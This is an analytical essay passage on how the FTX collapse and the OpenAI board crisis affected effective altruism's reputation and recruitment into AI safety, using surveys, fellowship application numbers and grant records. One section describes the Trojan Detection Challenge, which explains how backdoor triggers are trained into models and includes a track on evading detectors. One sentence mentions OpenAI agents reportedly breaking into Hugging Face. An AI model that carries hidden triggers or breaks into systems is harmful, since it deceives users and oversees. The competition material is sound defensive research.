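Claire Zabel's memo is the best evidence against the obvious explanation for all this, that effective altruism's leaders wanted to protect AI safety after FTX made the movement an embarrassment. Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the movement's longtermist part, and she wrote the memo in July 2022, before FTX fell, for people attending a retreat. In the published version, *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) argued that recruiters who cared most about existential risk should talk more about that risk and less about effective altruism.

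Zabel's argument, which had little to do with scandal, was that people who think AI might soon kill them and their families do not need to compare causes quantitatively, or care about the distant future, before they want to prevent it. Recruits had needed the philosophy more ten years earlier, when advanced AI seemed remote. By 2022 AI had visibly improved, more credible people were making the case for alignment, and COVID-19 had made large disasters easier to imagine. She suspected that the old approach was losing capable people who found it too utilitarian or too abstract. Gates's ML researchers had made similar complaints about philosophy.

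Zabel did mention reputational harm, but in the opposite direction. Some effective altruists who worked on global health or animal welfare felt that talk of existential risk was damaging their own reputations. She also worried that it might be dishonest to introduce people to a broad project of doing good while expecting them to end up working on a few particular risks.

She lightly edited the memo before publishing it in June 2023, so some sentences may not date from before the fraud. But she marked several of her updates, and in one she wrote that progress in AI now seemed a stronger reason than the others on her list. Open Philanthropy's working group, which included her, also reported that her team had already begun shifting towards recruiting for particular causes, independently of the group.

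The FTX collapse clearly mattered to some people, though. The working group's account listed it first among the things that had prompted the discussion, ahead of rapid progress in AI and wider acceptance of concern about its risks. Michel Justen, one of the organisers of the expert survey, put similar questions to the wider movement in September 2023 and received 36 replies. In five comments, respondents worried that a close link with effective altruism would make the public sceptical of AI safety or hinder work such as policy advocacy, and in two that it might deter talented people. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and some of those who wanted separation worried that AI safety would take over effective altruism.

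People engaged in damage control should want to drop the name "effective altruism", whereas people following Zabel's plan should want to add new ways into the field and keep the old one. The working group's views mostly fit Zabel's plan. Seven of its eight members wanted to shift outreach towards particular causes, but none wanted to abandon the term, and all thought the movement's general conferences should continue. The experts' readiness to drop the name fits damage control better, but even that is ambiguous, because a name that needs a long explanation is a nuisance to an AI safety organisation even if the name isn't in disgrace.

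Some changes fit either explanation. In November 2023 Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, observed that over about six months the movement's organisations had been moving from the language of longtermism to that of global catastrophic risks. One of his examples was the Open Philanthropy team for longtermist community growth, which had been renamed "GCR Capacity Building". The new name followed the advice in Zabel's memo, but it would also have made sense as public relations after FTX. The trend began well before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so the board crisis did not start it.

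The most likely explanation is that AI's progress would have caused much of the separation anyway, and that FTX's collapse sped it up and gave more people a reason to support it. ChatGPT came out so soon after the collapse that the timing of the change does not reveal how much each contributed.

Some members of the movement criticized separation, though none based their arguments on FTX. Ollie Base, who helped run the expert survey, broadly agreed with Zabel but pointed out that people hesitate to contradict a funder. He also suggested that if effective altruists had settled on a simple message about effective charities in the early 2010s, they might have taken much longer to turn to AI. Another reader feared that a movement built on existential risk alone would become more dogmatic, because its members would no longer have to compare that risk with other causes.

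A machine learning doctoral student who joins one of the separate AI safety groups that have since grown up at universities may never hear about effective altruism, in which case FTX is unlikely to put her off. But a sceptical professor who knows where the group's money comes from may suspect that something is being hidden. One respondent to the 2023 leaders' survey seems to have foreseen this suspicion, and urged effective altruists to acknowledge their history, including FTX, rather than rebrand.

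## Recruiting: student and public opinion, and application numbers

In the months after FTX collapsed, few students connected the scandal with AI safety work, mostly because they had never heard of effective altruism, so it could have put off only a few of them. Effective altruism still attracted far fewer new people in 2023 than in 2022, while AI safety programmes grew so popular that they now reject most applicants. Some recruits did leave the movement for AI safety, but most of the available figures would look much the same if the two trends involved different people making unrelated decisions.

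### What students knew about FTX

Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed university students who had no connection with effective altruism. Most had never come across it. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewed, according to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* The count rises to 18 if oblique references are included.

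Effective altruists disagreed about how to present those 18 students. They were 1.1% of everyone surveyed, which implies a total of about 1,600 people, but a commenter on the movement's forum pointed out that they were 7.7% of the students who knew what effective altruism was. An AI safety group that advertises to a whole computer science department has little to fear if 1% of students link effective altruism with a fraud, but a group that recruits mainly from people who already read about existential risk has more reason to worry about the 7.7%. That figure is based on only 233 students, so its margin of error is about 3.4 points and the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 11%.

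The wording of the questions is a bigger problem than the choice of percentage. Interviewers asked students what they thought effective altruism meant, and where and when they had first heard of it. A student who learned about the movement from a friend in 2021, and turned against it when FTX collapsed in November 2022, could have answered truthfully without mentioning FTX. Another commenter suggested asking directly whether people had concerns about the movement or negative opinions of it. Without such a question, the 7.7% is a minimum for the share of these students who associated effective altruism with FTX, and it doesn't show how many were bothered by the connection.

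People who ran student groups weren't very worried either. In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked organisers how concerned they were about their group's image on campus, and their answers averaged 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effects, though one thought this might change in the autumn. An organiser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had expected the movement's scandals to do much more damage among top students, but found that most saw the FTX crash as an example of cryptocurrency being crazy or fake. However, organisers mainly talk to students who turn up, so they are unlikely to hear from anyone who decided to stay away.

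### The American public, and people more like ML researchers

Polls of the general public show even less awareness of effective altruism when pollsters check whether respondents know what it is. In 2023 YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with the movement, which Rethink Priorities thought very unlikely. From its own poll that October, Rethink Priorities estimated that 16% would claim to have heard of it, but only about 3% seemed to know what it was, and about 1% passed a stricter test.

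Rethink Priorities has since run two waves of a larger survey called Pulse, with 4,890 US adults between July and September 2024 and about 5,600 between February and April 2025. In both waves, it estimated that 12% of adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism but only 1–2% really had. Many of the rest were probably guessing from the words, since 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities had made up. *Pulse 2024* found no reliable rise in awareness of effective altruism since FTX collapsed. In early 2025, far more Americans recognised FTX (16%) and Bankman-Fried (20%) than had really heard of effective altruism, though both figures were slightly lower than the year before.

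In the 2025 wave, 65–70% of the few people who knew about effective altruism had a positive opinion of it and 20–28% had a negative one. But those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 for those who had not. A poll in February and March 2023 found a gap in the same direction.

This is the closest thing in the polls to evidence of reputational harm, and it is fairly weak. If 1–2% of the 2025 sample knew of effective altruism, the comparison covers only about 55 to 110 people. Those who recognised FTX probably followed the news more closely and so had also read more of the other criticisms of the movement. The ratings are also of effective altruism, and Rethink Priorities didn't report what the same people thought of AI safety.

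Low public awareness of effective altruism is only weak evidence that FTX left ML researchers' opinions unchanged. Americans were more likely to know about effective altruism if they were male, between 25 and 45, well paid and highly educated, and people who had attended certain elite universities knew more about it than other graduates. Many people who publish at machine learning conferences fit this description. A professor at Berkeley or a research engineer in San Francisco is much more likely than the average American to have met an effective altruist, and so to have an opinion that FTX could change.

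At least one effective altruist noticed this gap in 2023 and asked, in a comment on the early polls, whether anyone had studied or planned to study people in overlapping circles, such as ML researchers, academics at leading universities and the Bay Area technology scene. The commenter guessed that these people, who knew of the movement but didn't belong to it, could have a much lower opinion of it than either the public or its members. Someone replied that such a survey would be useful but that they knew of no plans for one.

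### The movement's growth stopped

Behaviour changed much more than one would expect from the polls. In October 2023 an effective altruist collected publicly available figures on the movement, largely from its own organisations' dashboards, and found that most began falling when FTX went bankrupt.

| Measure | Before FTX collapsed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | Up by 289 a month on average, June 2020 to November 2022 | Down by 153 a month on average, December 2022 to September 2023 |
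| People donating through EA Funds, the movement's pooled grant funds | More than a year earlier in every month for which a comparison was possible | About 10% fewer than a year earlier at the start of 2023, and 20% fewer by September |
| Active logged-in users of the movement's forum | 143% more in October 2022 than a year earlier | About the same in August 2023 as in August 2022 |
| New pledges to give away a share of income | Not given as a monthly average | About 70% fewer in 2023 than in 2022 |

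The giving season is a sharper test than the annual comparisons. In December 2022, EA Funds had only 6% more donors than in November, compared with an average of 36% more over the previous five years. Falling technology stocks and cryptocurrencies had probably left some donors poorer, but markets had been falling for most of the year, and the number of donors had kept growing until then.

However, comparisons with 2022 exaggerate the damage, because 2022 was an unusually good year. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out that summer with a large publicity campaign, and monthly visits to effective altruism's homepage rose from the usual 10,000 to 20,000 to about 50,000 in October. They nearly doubled in November, when FTX collapsed, but many of those visitors were presumably reading about the fraud. Visits to the page introducing effective altruism fell to their lowest level since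 2017, although they may have been falling since February 2022, apart from a brief recovery when the book came out.

80,000 Hours, the careers charity that sends many people into AI safety, had a much better year. Its web traffic, podcast listening and applications for careers advice dipped in the first half of 2023, but its figures overall don't show a large effect from FTX. An employee argued that the movement was returning to a normal rate of growth. She also thought that 80,000 Hours might have done better than other organisations because it had the movement's largest outreach team, with three full-time staff. If so, an organisation can make up for a damaged reputation with advertising, and good figures don't mean that its reputation is intact.

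Another commenter thought that even flat figures were bad news. The public became much more interested in the dangers of AI, one of the movement's main causes, in 2023, so anyone who foresaw this in September 2022 would have expected effective altruism to boom. The commenter compared the movement to a company whose share price stays flat while the rest of its industry rises by a third.

James Herbert estimated that the number of people completing introductory courses in effective altruism (EA) at Dutch universities also fell by 27%, from about 291 in 2022 to about 212 in 2023. He gave this estimate on the movement's forum, in the discussion of *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* (Leong, 2024). Organisers had told him that there was "far less interest in EA programmes but a lot of interest" in AI safety ones. Leong wrote that student groups in Sydney had struggled, but he blamed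 much of this on students coming to campus less after the pandemic.

The pledges have since recovered. Giving What We Can, the charity that runs them, counts only pledges to give at least 10% of income in its most prominent figures. It recorded 600 new ones in 2023 and almost 900 in 2024, according to its *What we achieved together*. There were 1,080 in 2025, and Klijnstra gives the 2026 target as about 1,500. Giving What We Can attributes the earlier slowdown partly to slower growth in effective altruism and partly to its own strategy, since it only began to concentrate on pledges in early 2024. The recovery may therefore be due more to better marketing than to any improvement in effective altruism's reputation.

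These later pledges are also among the few figures that cover the OpenAI board crisis. Pledges rose by half in the year after both Bankman-Fried's conviction and the attempt to remove Altman, although the person who compiled the 2023 figures had expected things to get worse as the trial introduced more people to effective altruism. The board crisis could still have hurt the movement among people who work on AI, who have more reason than the average donor to care about OpenAI.

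### AI safety programmes kept growing

AI safety student groups barely existed when FTX collapsed. Within a few years there were about 70, according to people who run them. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities in July 2026. They were looking for students to start more. They cite a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers.

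The best-known application figures come from MATS, a fellowship in which about 120 early-career researchers at a time spend a few months on a safety project with a mentor. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Ryan Kidd, one of the programme's two directors, writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications from would-be fellows are growing 1.8-fold a year. At that rate they would rise about sixfold in three years (1.8³ ≈ 5.8). A twentyfold rise would require growth of about 2.7-fold a year.

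The two figures may cover different periods or count different things. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Applicants per place therefore rose almost eightfold, and applications could have risen twentyfold if the number of places grew about 2.6-fold. But the 4.3% includes people who began an application and didn't complete every stage. Excluding them raises the 2025 rate to about 7% and makes the growth look smaller.

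Growth in applications may have slowed recently. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, an offer rate of 5.7%. That is slightly higher than in 2025, although MATS had changed its selection process and may have counted applicants differently.

MATS has seen no sign that scandal drove away its best applicants, which could happen even if the total number held steady. It reports that mentors' ratings, scores on a coding test and the jobs fellows go on to get have all improved. But MATS has so many more applicants to choose from that it could pick better fellows even if some excellent candidates no longer applied.

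The most recent surge is at SPAR, a part-time research programme that people can join remotely. It received 6,000 applications for its latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, according to Kairos (2026), which runs it. Many of the additional applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose. Kairos says many applicants traced their interest to recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or OpenAI's agents breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A first-year student who applied that autumn would have been about 14 when FTX collapsed, and might know of Bankman-Fried only from old news stories.

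People are also finding jobs in the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 489 full-time staff at 45 organisations doing non-technical AI safety work, such as policy and advocacy. Growth seems to have sped up from about 2023, though a straight line from 2010 to 2025 also fits the data well. The number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300. Researchers choose these labels themselves and their colleagues can see them, so at least a few hundred were willing to be publicly associated with AI governance.

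### Did recruits move from the movement to the cause?

The FTX collapse may have made effective altruism unattractive without affecting AI safety, so that recruits who might once have joined effective altruism went straight into AI safety. The strongest evidence for this comes from universities where students could choose between the two. In the academic year when FTX collapsed, the MIT organiser received about five times as many applications for AI safety programmes as for effective altruism ones, after putting similar effort into advertising each. The ratio was higher among students with relevant skills. About two dozen people who had won or done very well in international competitions, or had serious research experience, took part in the AI safety programmes, and very few of them took part in the effective altruism ones. The organiser believed that Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen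 a similar pattern, with somewhat smaller ratios.

A five-to-one ratio in a single year isn't evidence of a change, however. To show that FTX mattered, the organiser would have needed the ratio from the year before, when MIT's AI safety group was only getting started. Students at a technical university might always have preferred a course on neural networks to one on comparing charities. The organiser similarly expected any group with a specific subject to attract more people who are good at that subject. The organiser had also helped to set up an AI safety group and was arguing for putting more resources into such groups.

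Many of the 70 or so AI safety groups began inside effective altruism groups and later became more independent, so at least their organisers switched from one to the other. But that may not have been because of FTX. Effective altruism's leaders favoured separate groups, and a student who had joined the movement mainly because of AI could have left because a better group had opened nearby.

In the Netherlands, completions of effective altruism courses fell by 79 in a year. Nobody has reported whether the missing students took an AI safety course instead, gave up on both, or would have signed up for anything. Herbert's impression that interest had shifted came from organisers, who could see participation falling in effective altruism and rising in AI safety, but not necessarily whether the same people had moved from one to the other.

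The loss of FTX's grants, which had paid for a great deal of recruitment in 2022, explains some of the divergence. The Centre for Effective Altruism also restricted its university support programme to new groups, and the organisers of a conference in Berlin had to limit attendance in 2023 because their budget had shrunk. Because advertising and events were cut at the same time as the scandal, the fall in new members overstates how many people the scandal put off.

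AI safety had the opposite experience once other donors replaced FTX. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and its programme for student organisers has grown from 15 people a semester to more than 100. The number of groups therefore partly reflects how much a donor tied to effective altruism will spend on them. Applications are better evidence of what students want, but they also depend on advertising. MATS promoted its summer 2023 programme more widely than before, including on Twitter and on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels about AI safety. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* reports that these channels had not yet produced a large influx of applicants, so advertising probably explains only a little of the growth.

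MATS may also have gained from the failure of its competitors. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd recalled that in the summer of 2022 "everyone was getting their project funded", much of it with money from the Future Fund. MATS never took the Future Fund's money, and he thinks it is one of the few field-building projects of that period to have survived. MATS's application numbers alone give too rosy a picture of the field, because the projects that closed no longer report theirs, and some of their would-be applicants presumably went to MATS.

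The release of ChatGPT could by itself explain much of AI safety's growth, but it doesn't explain effective altruism's decline well. ChatGPT gave people no reason to unsubscribe from a newsletter about doing good, and the newsletter began losing subscribers in the month Bankman-Fried was arrested. Effective altruism therefore very probably lost recruits and donors because of FTX, both through the loss of FTX's money and through the association with its name. None of the AI safety figures shows a comparable drop after either the FTX collapse or the OpenAI board crisis.

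As with the conference papers, though, rapid growth could hide a modest loss. If one in ten of the people who would have applied to MATS in 2026 stayed away because they associated AI safety with effective altruism, the programme lost about 245 applications, and its staff had no way of noticing.

### Senior researchers, and the people who stayed away

Nearly all of this evidence concerns students and people early in their careers. Established ML researchers don't apply for fellowships, but some apply to be mentors. According to Kidd, applications to mentor at MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications from fellows. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Mentoring is a public commitment that takes a lot of time, so this growth suggests that applicants aren't embarrassed to be associated with MATS, despite its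 close ties to effective altruist donors. However, MATS doesn't seem to have published how many of these applicants came from outside AI safety. If most were former fellows and staff at safety organisations, the growth is weak evidence of opinion in the rest of machine learning.

Student organisers have had more trouble recruiting people further along in their careers. When organisers from 13 AI safety groups pooled their experience, they were very confident that graduate students were hard to attract and that most large groups did too little to reach academic staff. Graduate students are busy, and an introductory reading group has little to offer someone who already publishes in the field. The organisers did not blame effective altruism. They had most success when they asked graduate students to mentor others or present their own research. At MIT and similar universities, graduate students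 and professors had been more willing to take part in AI safety groups than in groups for effective altruism or existential risk, as one would expect if they were drawn to the subject but not to the movement.

The same organisers did worry about the association. Around 15 of them voted on claims about how to run a group. They voted 9 to 3.5 against the claim that it was fine to hold joint social events with the university's effective altruism club, and 8 to 0.5 for the claim that a group should try to work with an AI ethics club if there was one. (Half votes presumably came from people who were torn.) So these organisers were more willing to be associated with AI ethics, whose leaders often criticise them, than with effective altruism, the movement many of their groups had come from.

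Their reasons for favouring separate groups included effective altruism's reputation and the risk that students interested in only one of the two subjects would avoid a joint group. They were less sure whether AI safety groups should actively keep their distance, because some organisers ran both clubs and thought that each motivated members of the other. They reasonably suspected that effective altruism kept some students away, but none reported counting such students.

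One of the few specific accounts of people being put off is from May 2026, when Josh Hogarty, a first-year organiser of a university effective altruism group, replied to Leong's old question. Of about 200 people who visited the group's stall at a clubs fair, one man came to complain that the movement helps rich people feel good while they do bad things behind the scenes. Later, another club pulled out of a joint event it had begun to advertise, because its members had raised concerns about effective altruism. Hogarty suspected that FTX was the cause of both incidents, but as far as he knew the man at the stall hadn't mentioned it, and the other club hadn't said what its members' concerns were.

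Both incidents in Leong's thread also involved an effective altruism group. An AI safety group at the same university might have kept its partner, or lost it as soon as someone looked up who funded its events.

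## Grants, partnerships and a government appointment: case reports on collaboration

Academics usually thank their funders in print, so it is easier to check who accepted money than who privately disapproved of the donor. After FTX collapsed, several research groups took money from Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's other big donor, and said so openly. Reports of partners pulling out are vaguer and mostly concern groups that use the effective altruism name. The most famous case involving scientists, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is based on an article with anonymous sources.

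### Where the Future Fund's money went

By the end of June 2022, four months after its launch, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. In its June 2022 update, the fund classified 76 of them, worth about $20 million, as artificial intelligence. Most of the AI grants came through "regrantors", more than a hundred people whom the fund had given budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to spend on projects they thought promising. The fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

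Some of the money was meant for ordinary university departments. The fund awarded $1.5 million to Cornell for Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. It offered up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer programme to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students. It also offered more than twenty small grants to undergraduates and other university students for summer projects, mainly in AI safety. Finally, it promised AI Impacts up to $250,000 to repeat its 2016 survey of AI researchers. The repeat survey is the best evidence of what ML researchers thought before FTX collapsed, and FTX helped pay for it if the money arrived.

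In *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, the Reuters journalist Howcroft (2023) counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Princeton, Brown and Cambridge, with awards of more than $100,000 each. University-linked projects accounted for more than $13 million in total, though some did not concern AI.

The fund had hoped to find people outside its usual circles, but by its own account mostly failed. It received over 1,700 applications in an open call and funded 69. Most of the applications that interested it came from effective altruists or from people already working in its chosen areas. The grantees are therefore a poor sample of ML researchers. Someone who asked effective altruists for money in March 2022 probably thought fairly well of them, or at least didn't mind the association.

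### Who paid for the prizes

Prizes could reach researchers who had never asked effective altruists for support. One regrantor chose to give $50,000 to the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2022. A neural trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a patch of odd pixels in an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Competitors received large sets of neural networks and had to work out which contained trojans, what answer each trojan would produce and what its trigger looked like. In another track, they had to build trojans that existing detectors would miss.

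The Trojan Detection Challenge offered $10,000 for the best detector, according to its website. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries. Given one tampered network and one clean one, the winning detector would rate the tampered one as more suspicious 99.98% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the best existing method. Researchers could compete out of an interest in computer security, without having any opinion about human extinction.

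FTX probably didn't pay for any of it. Mazeika and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, "who provided the prize fund", and don't mention the Future Fund. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, one of the competition's organisers. The grant was mainly for a philosophy fellowship, but it also covered prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023). (Moskovitz and Tuna make many of their grants through Good Ventures.) The simplest explanation is that the Future Fund collapsed before it paid and Open Philanthropy provided the money instead. Alternatively, the organisers might have received FTX's money and decided not to spend it.

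So the collapse did not stop ML researchers from encountering AI safety in friendly settings here, as had been feared once the prizes were gone. The Future Fund had also awarded $30,000 for three best-paper prizes at a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand deliberate attacks) at ECCV, a large computer vision conference. Open Philanthropy's grant also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness, possibly the same one.

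A separate workshop at NeurIPS 2022 offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained how their work could reduce catastrophic or existential risks from AI, according to the ML Safety Newsletter. It is unclear from Open Philanthropy's description of its grant whether the grant also paid for these prizes.

Two years later, after both scandals, Open Philanthropy gave $30,000 for prizes at a NeurIPS 2024 competition on the safety of language models and AI agents. The field's leading conference evidently still hosted safety competitions backed by effective altruist money. That is mildly reassuring for AI safety, though conference organisers may give little thought to who funds a small prize, and competitors even less.

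### Stranded grantees

People who had been counting on a grant were in a much worse position. Three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Service (2022) wrote in *Crypto Company's Collapse Strands Scientists* that it was unclear how much of the $132 million the Future Fund had paid out. Many of the affected scientists did not work on AI. Josh Morrison, whose pandemic preparedness group had received $375,000 from the Future Fund and its parent foundation, called the situation "definitely a mess".

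Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. He was relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant that had not arrived when FTX collapsed. At first he did not realise that the news affected him. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day.

Students who had already received their money worried that they might have to return it. A US bankruptcy court can order people to return payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, so that the money can go to creditors. On 5 February 2023, FTX's new management asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month and warned that it might sue those who refused. The announcement did not refer specifically to the Future Fund, so grantees did not know whether it applied to them.

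One American student told Howcroft that they had received more than $150,000 and were trying to return it. Based on the numbers in online groups, the student believed that hundreds of others had received grants of $10,000 to $50,000. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, and many planned to wait and see. He said it was too early to know how hard FTX would pursue small claims. FTX had two years from the bankruptcy to file them, so recipients could have worried until November 2024, a year after the OpenAI board crisis.

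These people may all have stopped working on AI safety without thinking any less of it. Kettnaker left Cambridge because he couldn't pay his fees. A committed safety researcher might have returned a grant for fear of a lawsuit, or because they felt that the money belonged to FTX's customers.

The episode did, however, give researchers a practical reason to be warier of donors. A professor who had watched a colleague consult a bankruptcy lawyer over a grant might well have hesitated before accepting one from a new, rich and unfamiliar foundation. This distrust would apply equally to a cryptocurrency billionaire who wanted to fund cancer research, so it isn't specific to AI safety.

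In *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, the machine learning newsletter The Batch said it was "appalled by the scope and brazenness of FTX's deceit" but grateful to donors who support AI research of all kinds, and it advised organisations to vet donors carefully. It treated the safety groups as victims who might struggle to find money elsewhere, and did not suggest that they shared the guilt. This was only one newsletter's editorial, but it was written for ML practitioners within weeks of the fraud.

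### Who took the next donor's money

After the FTX collapse, Open Philanthropy, another donor close to effective altruism, soon opened an emergency application process for Future Fund grantees in fields that included AI safety and biosecurity, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. How researchers who had lost their grants responded to this offer of replacement funding can help separate the effects of lost money from those of lost reputation.

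Through one such call, Open Philanthropy awarded the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for research led by Tom Goldstein, an ML professor, on how neural networks generalise to data they did not see in training. Open Philanthropy says it sought applications for this funding to help grantees affected by the Future Fund's collapse.

Goldstein's group applied to effective altruism's largest remaining funder at what would have been an obvious time to distance itself from the movement. Goldstein, an established ML professor, was therefore willing to have his name on that funder's website after the fraud, under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI.

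This is only one grant, though, and the group was easier to persuade than most. The call was aimed at people who had already dealt with the Future Fund and badly needed another funder. Goldstein could also take the money without endorsing any forecast about superintelligence, because the research was on generalisation, which ML researchers care about anyway. A well-funded professor who was sceptical of AI risk and had no previous connection to the movement would be a far better test.

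Other researchers have also disclosed such money since the two scandals. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) thanks Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship for supporting one of its authors, alongside funders that include the US Office of Naval Research and the Alan Turing Institute. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists use large AI models, lists Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures between Microsoft and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Both papers list Open Philanthropy as they would any other funder.

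Acknowledgements like these are weaker evidence of comfort with the donor than they seem. Researchers generally have to disclose their grants, so they may be thanking the donor more out of politeness or to comply with a conference's rules. The fellowship may also date from before FTX collapsed. And some academics receive the money indirectly. Open Philanthropy has given $12 million to a safety nonprofit that makes its own grants to researchers at universities such as Berkeley and Santa Barbara. Those researchers may feel less tied to effective altruism than if Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, paid them directly.

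Refusals are much harder to find, because a professor who decides not to apply has nothing to disclose and little reason to announce the decision if colleagues depend on the same donor. Open Philanthropy could measure this better than anyone, by comparing how often ML professors ignored or declined its approaches before and after November 2022, ideally alongside how often the same people turned down other foundations. Without such a comparison, the grants show that the association did not deter everyone, but not how many people it deterred.

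### Partners who withdrew

Effective altruists have described partners who distanced themselves from the movement, but their accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge them. A representative of EA Netherlands, which supports Dutch effective altruism groups, wrote that friendly organisations had told it they did not want to be publicly associated with it because the movement's brand had become "a major drawback among their key stakeholders", especially in the United States. The representative was replying to research that showed low public awareness of effective altruism and mostly favourable opinions among people who knew it, and did not want readers to conclude that the movement had no reputational problem.

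This is the clearest example so far of people avoiding an association because of what third parties might think. The organisations were friendly but kept their distance because they expected funders, members or officials to disapprove.

The representative declined to name these organisations and did not say what they worked on, so there is no evidence that any of them employed ML researchers. The organisations objected to effective altruism's brand, and might not object to an AI safety group without it. The account also doesn't establish that FTX was the cause. The representative thought the problem was worst among very online Americans, both on the "woke" side and among supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Accelerationists would object to effective altruists' views on AI even if Bankman-Fried had been honest, and the OpenAI board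 crisis gave them a more relevant grievance than the fraud did.

The same pattern appeared in 2026, when a student club cancelled a joint event with Josh Hogarty's effective altruism group. In the discussion that Leong started, Hogarty said the club's leaders had been happy to collaborate until their own members objected. But he did not say what kind of club it was, so the incident is hardly evidence about ML researchers.

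### Congress and the AI Safety Institute

In Washington, people argued publicly about who should work with AI safety researchers. Following an executive order from President Biden, NIST, the part of the US Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards, set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the OpenAI board crisis. The institute was to write technical guidance on AI risks and pay outside researchers to study them.

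On 14 December, less than four weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, six leading members of the House science committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about those outside researchers. They complained that findings in AI safety "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from revising work in response to expert criticism, and that people in the field disagreed about its scope and definitions. They wanted NIST to hold recipients of safety grants to the same scientific standards as everyone else and asked for a briefing on how it would spend the money, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

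The members' letter criticizes how the field does its research, much as academics such as David Krueger criticize safety researchers who publish on LessWrong and skip peer review. The members' summary doesn't mention effective altruism, the FTX collapse or the OpenAI board crisis.

Journalists added the connection with effective altruism. Politico reported that NIST was considering a partnership with RAND, a large think tank that takes money from Open Philanthropy. In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, an anonymous AI policy professional said many people wondered how RAND could take both that money and government money. A NIST spokesperson said the agency was looking at ways to choose its research partners competitively.

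RAND's ties to the OpenAI board also drew criticism. A 2024 letter to RAND's head, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, criticized the think tank's closeness to AI companies. It cited Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND and had recently left OpenAI's board, and described her as an "effective altruism advocate". In this case, McCauley's link to the failed board did make her a less attractive partner. But the letter also accused RAND of helping the Biden administration censor Americans, so the criticism was at least partly partisan, and none of it came from ML researchers.

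### The reported revolt over Paul Christiano

The case that comes closest to scientists refusing to work with an effective altruist is from March 2024, when the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior job at the AI Safety Institute. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism "could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity". One source said that NIST had rushed his hiring and that nobody had known about it until that day. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had supposedly ordered the appointment.

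Few people with ties to effective altruism had better credentials in machine learning than Christiano, so he was not an obvious target for a complaint about amateurs. He has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers that became standard across the industry (NIST, 2024). He then founded the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on alignment, and started the project that became METR, an independent evaluator of advanced models.

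VentureBeat's evidence was thin. It cited "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. When effective altruists discussed the article, one argued that a reporter with sources inside the agency would have said so. Another replied that insiders might have insisted on vagueness so that their managers couldn't trace the leak. A third put the chance that the story was broadly correct above 50%, but said it would be misleading if only one or two people had threatened to leave. VentureBeat referred to "staff members and scientists" without saying how many.

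The only expert whom VentureBeat quoted by name took a middle position. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the work that the executive order required, such as testing whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. He also sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate what he called hypothetical risks. If the appointment drove the best of them away, he said, Raimondo should think again. (The Federation had itself been promised $1 million by the Future Fund for work on immigration and AI policy, though nothing suggests that this affected his opinion.)

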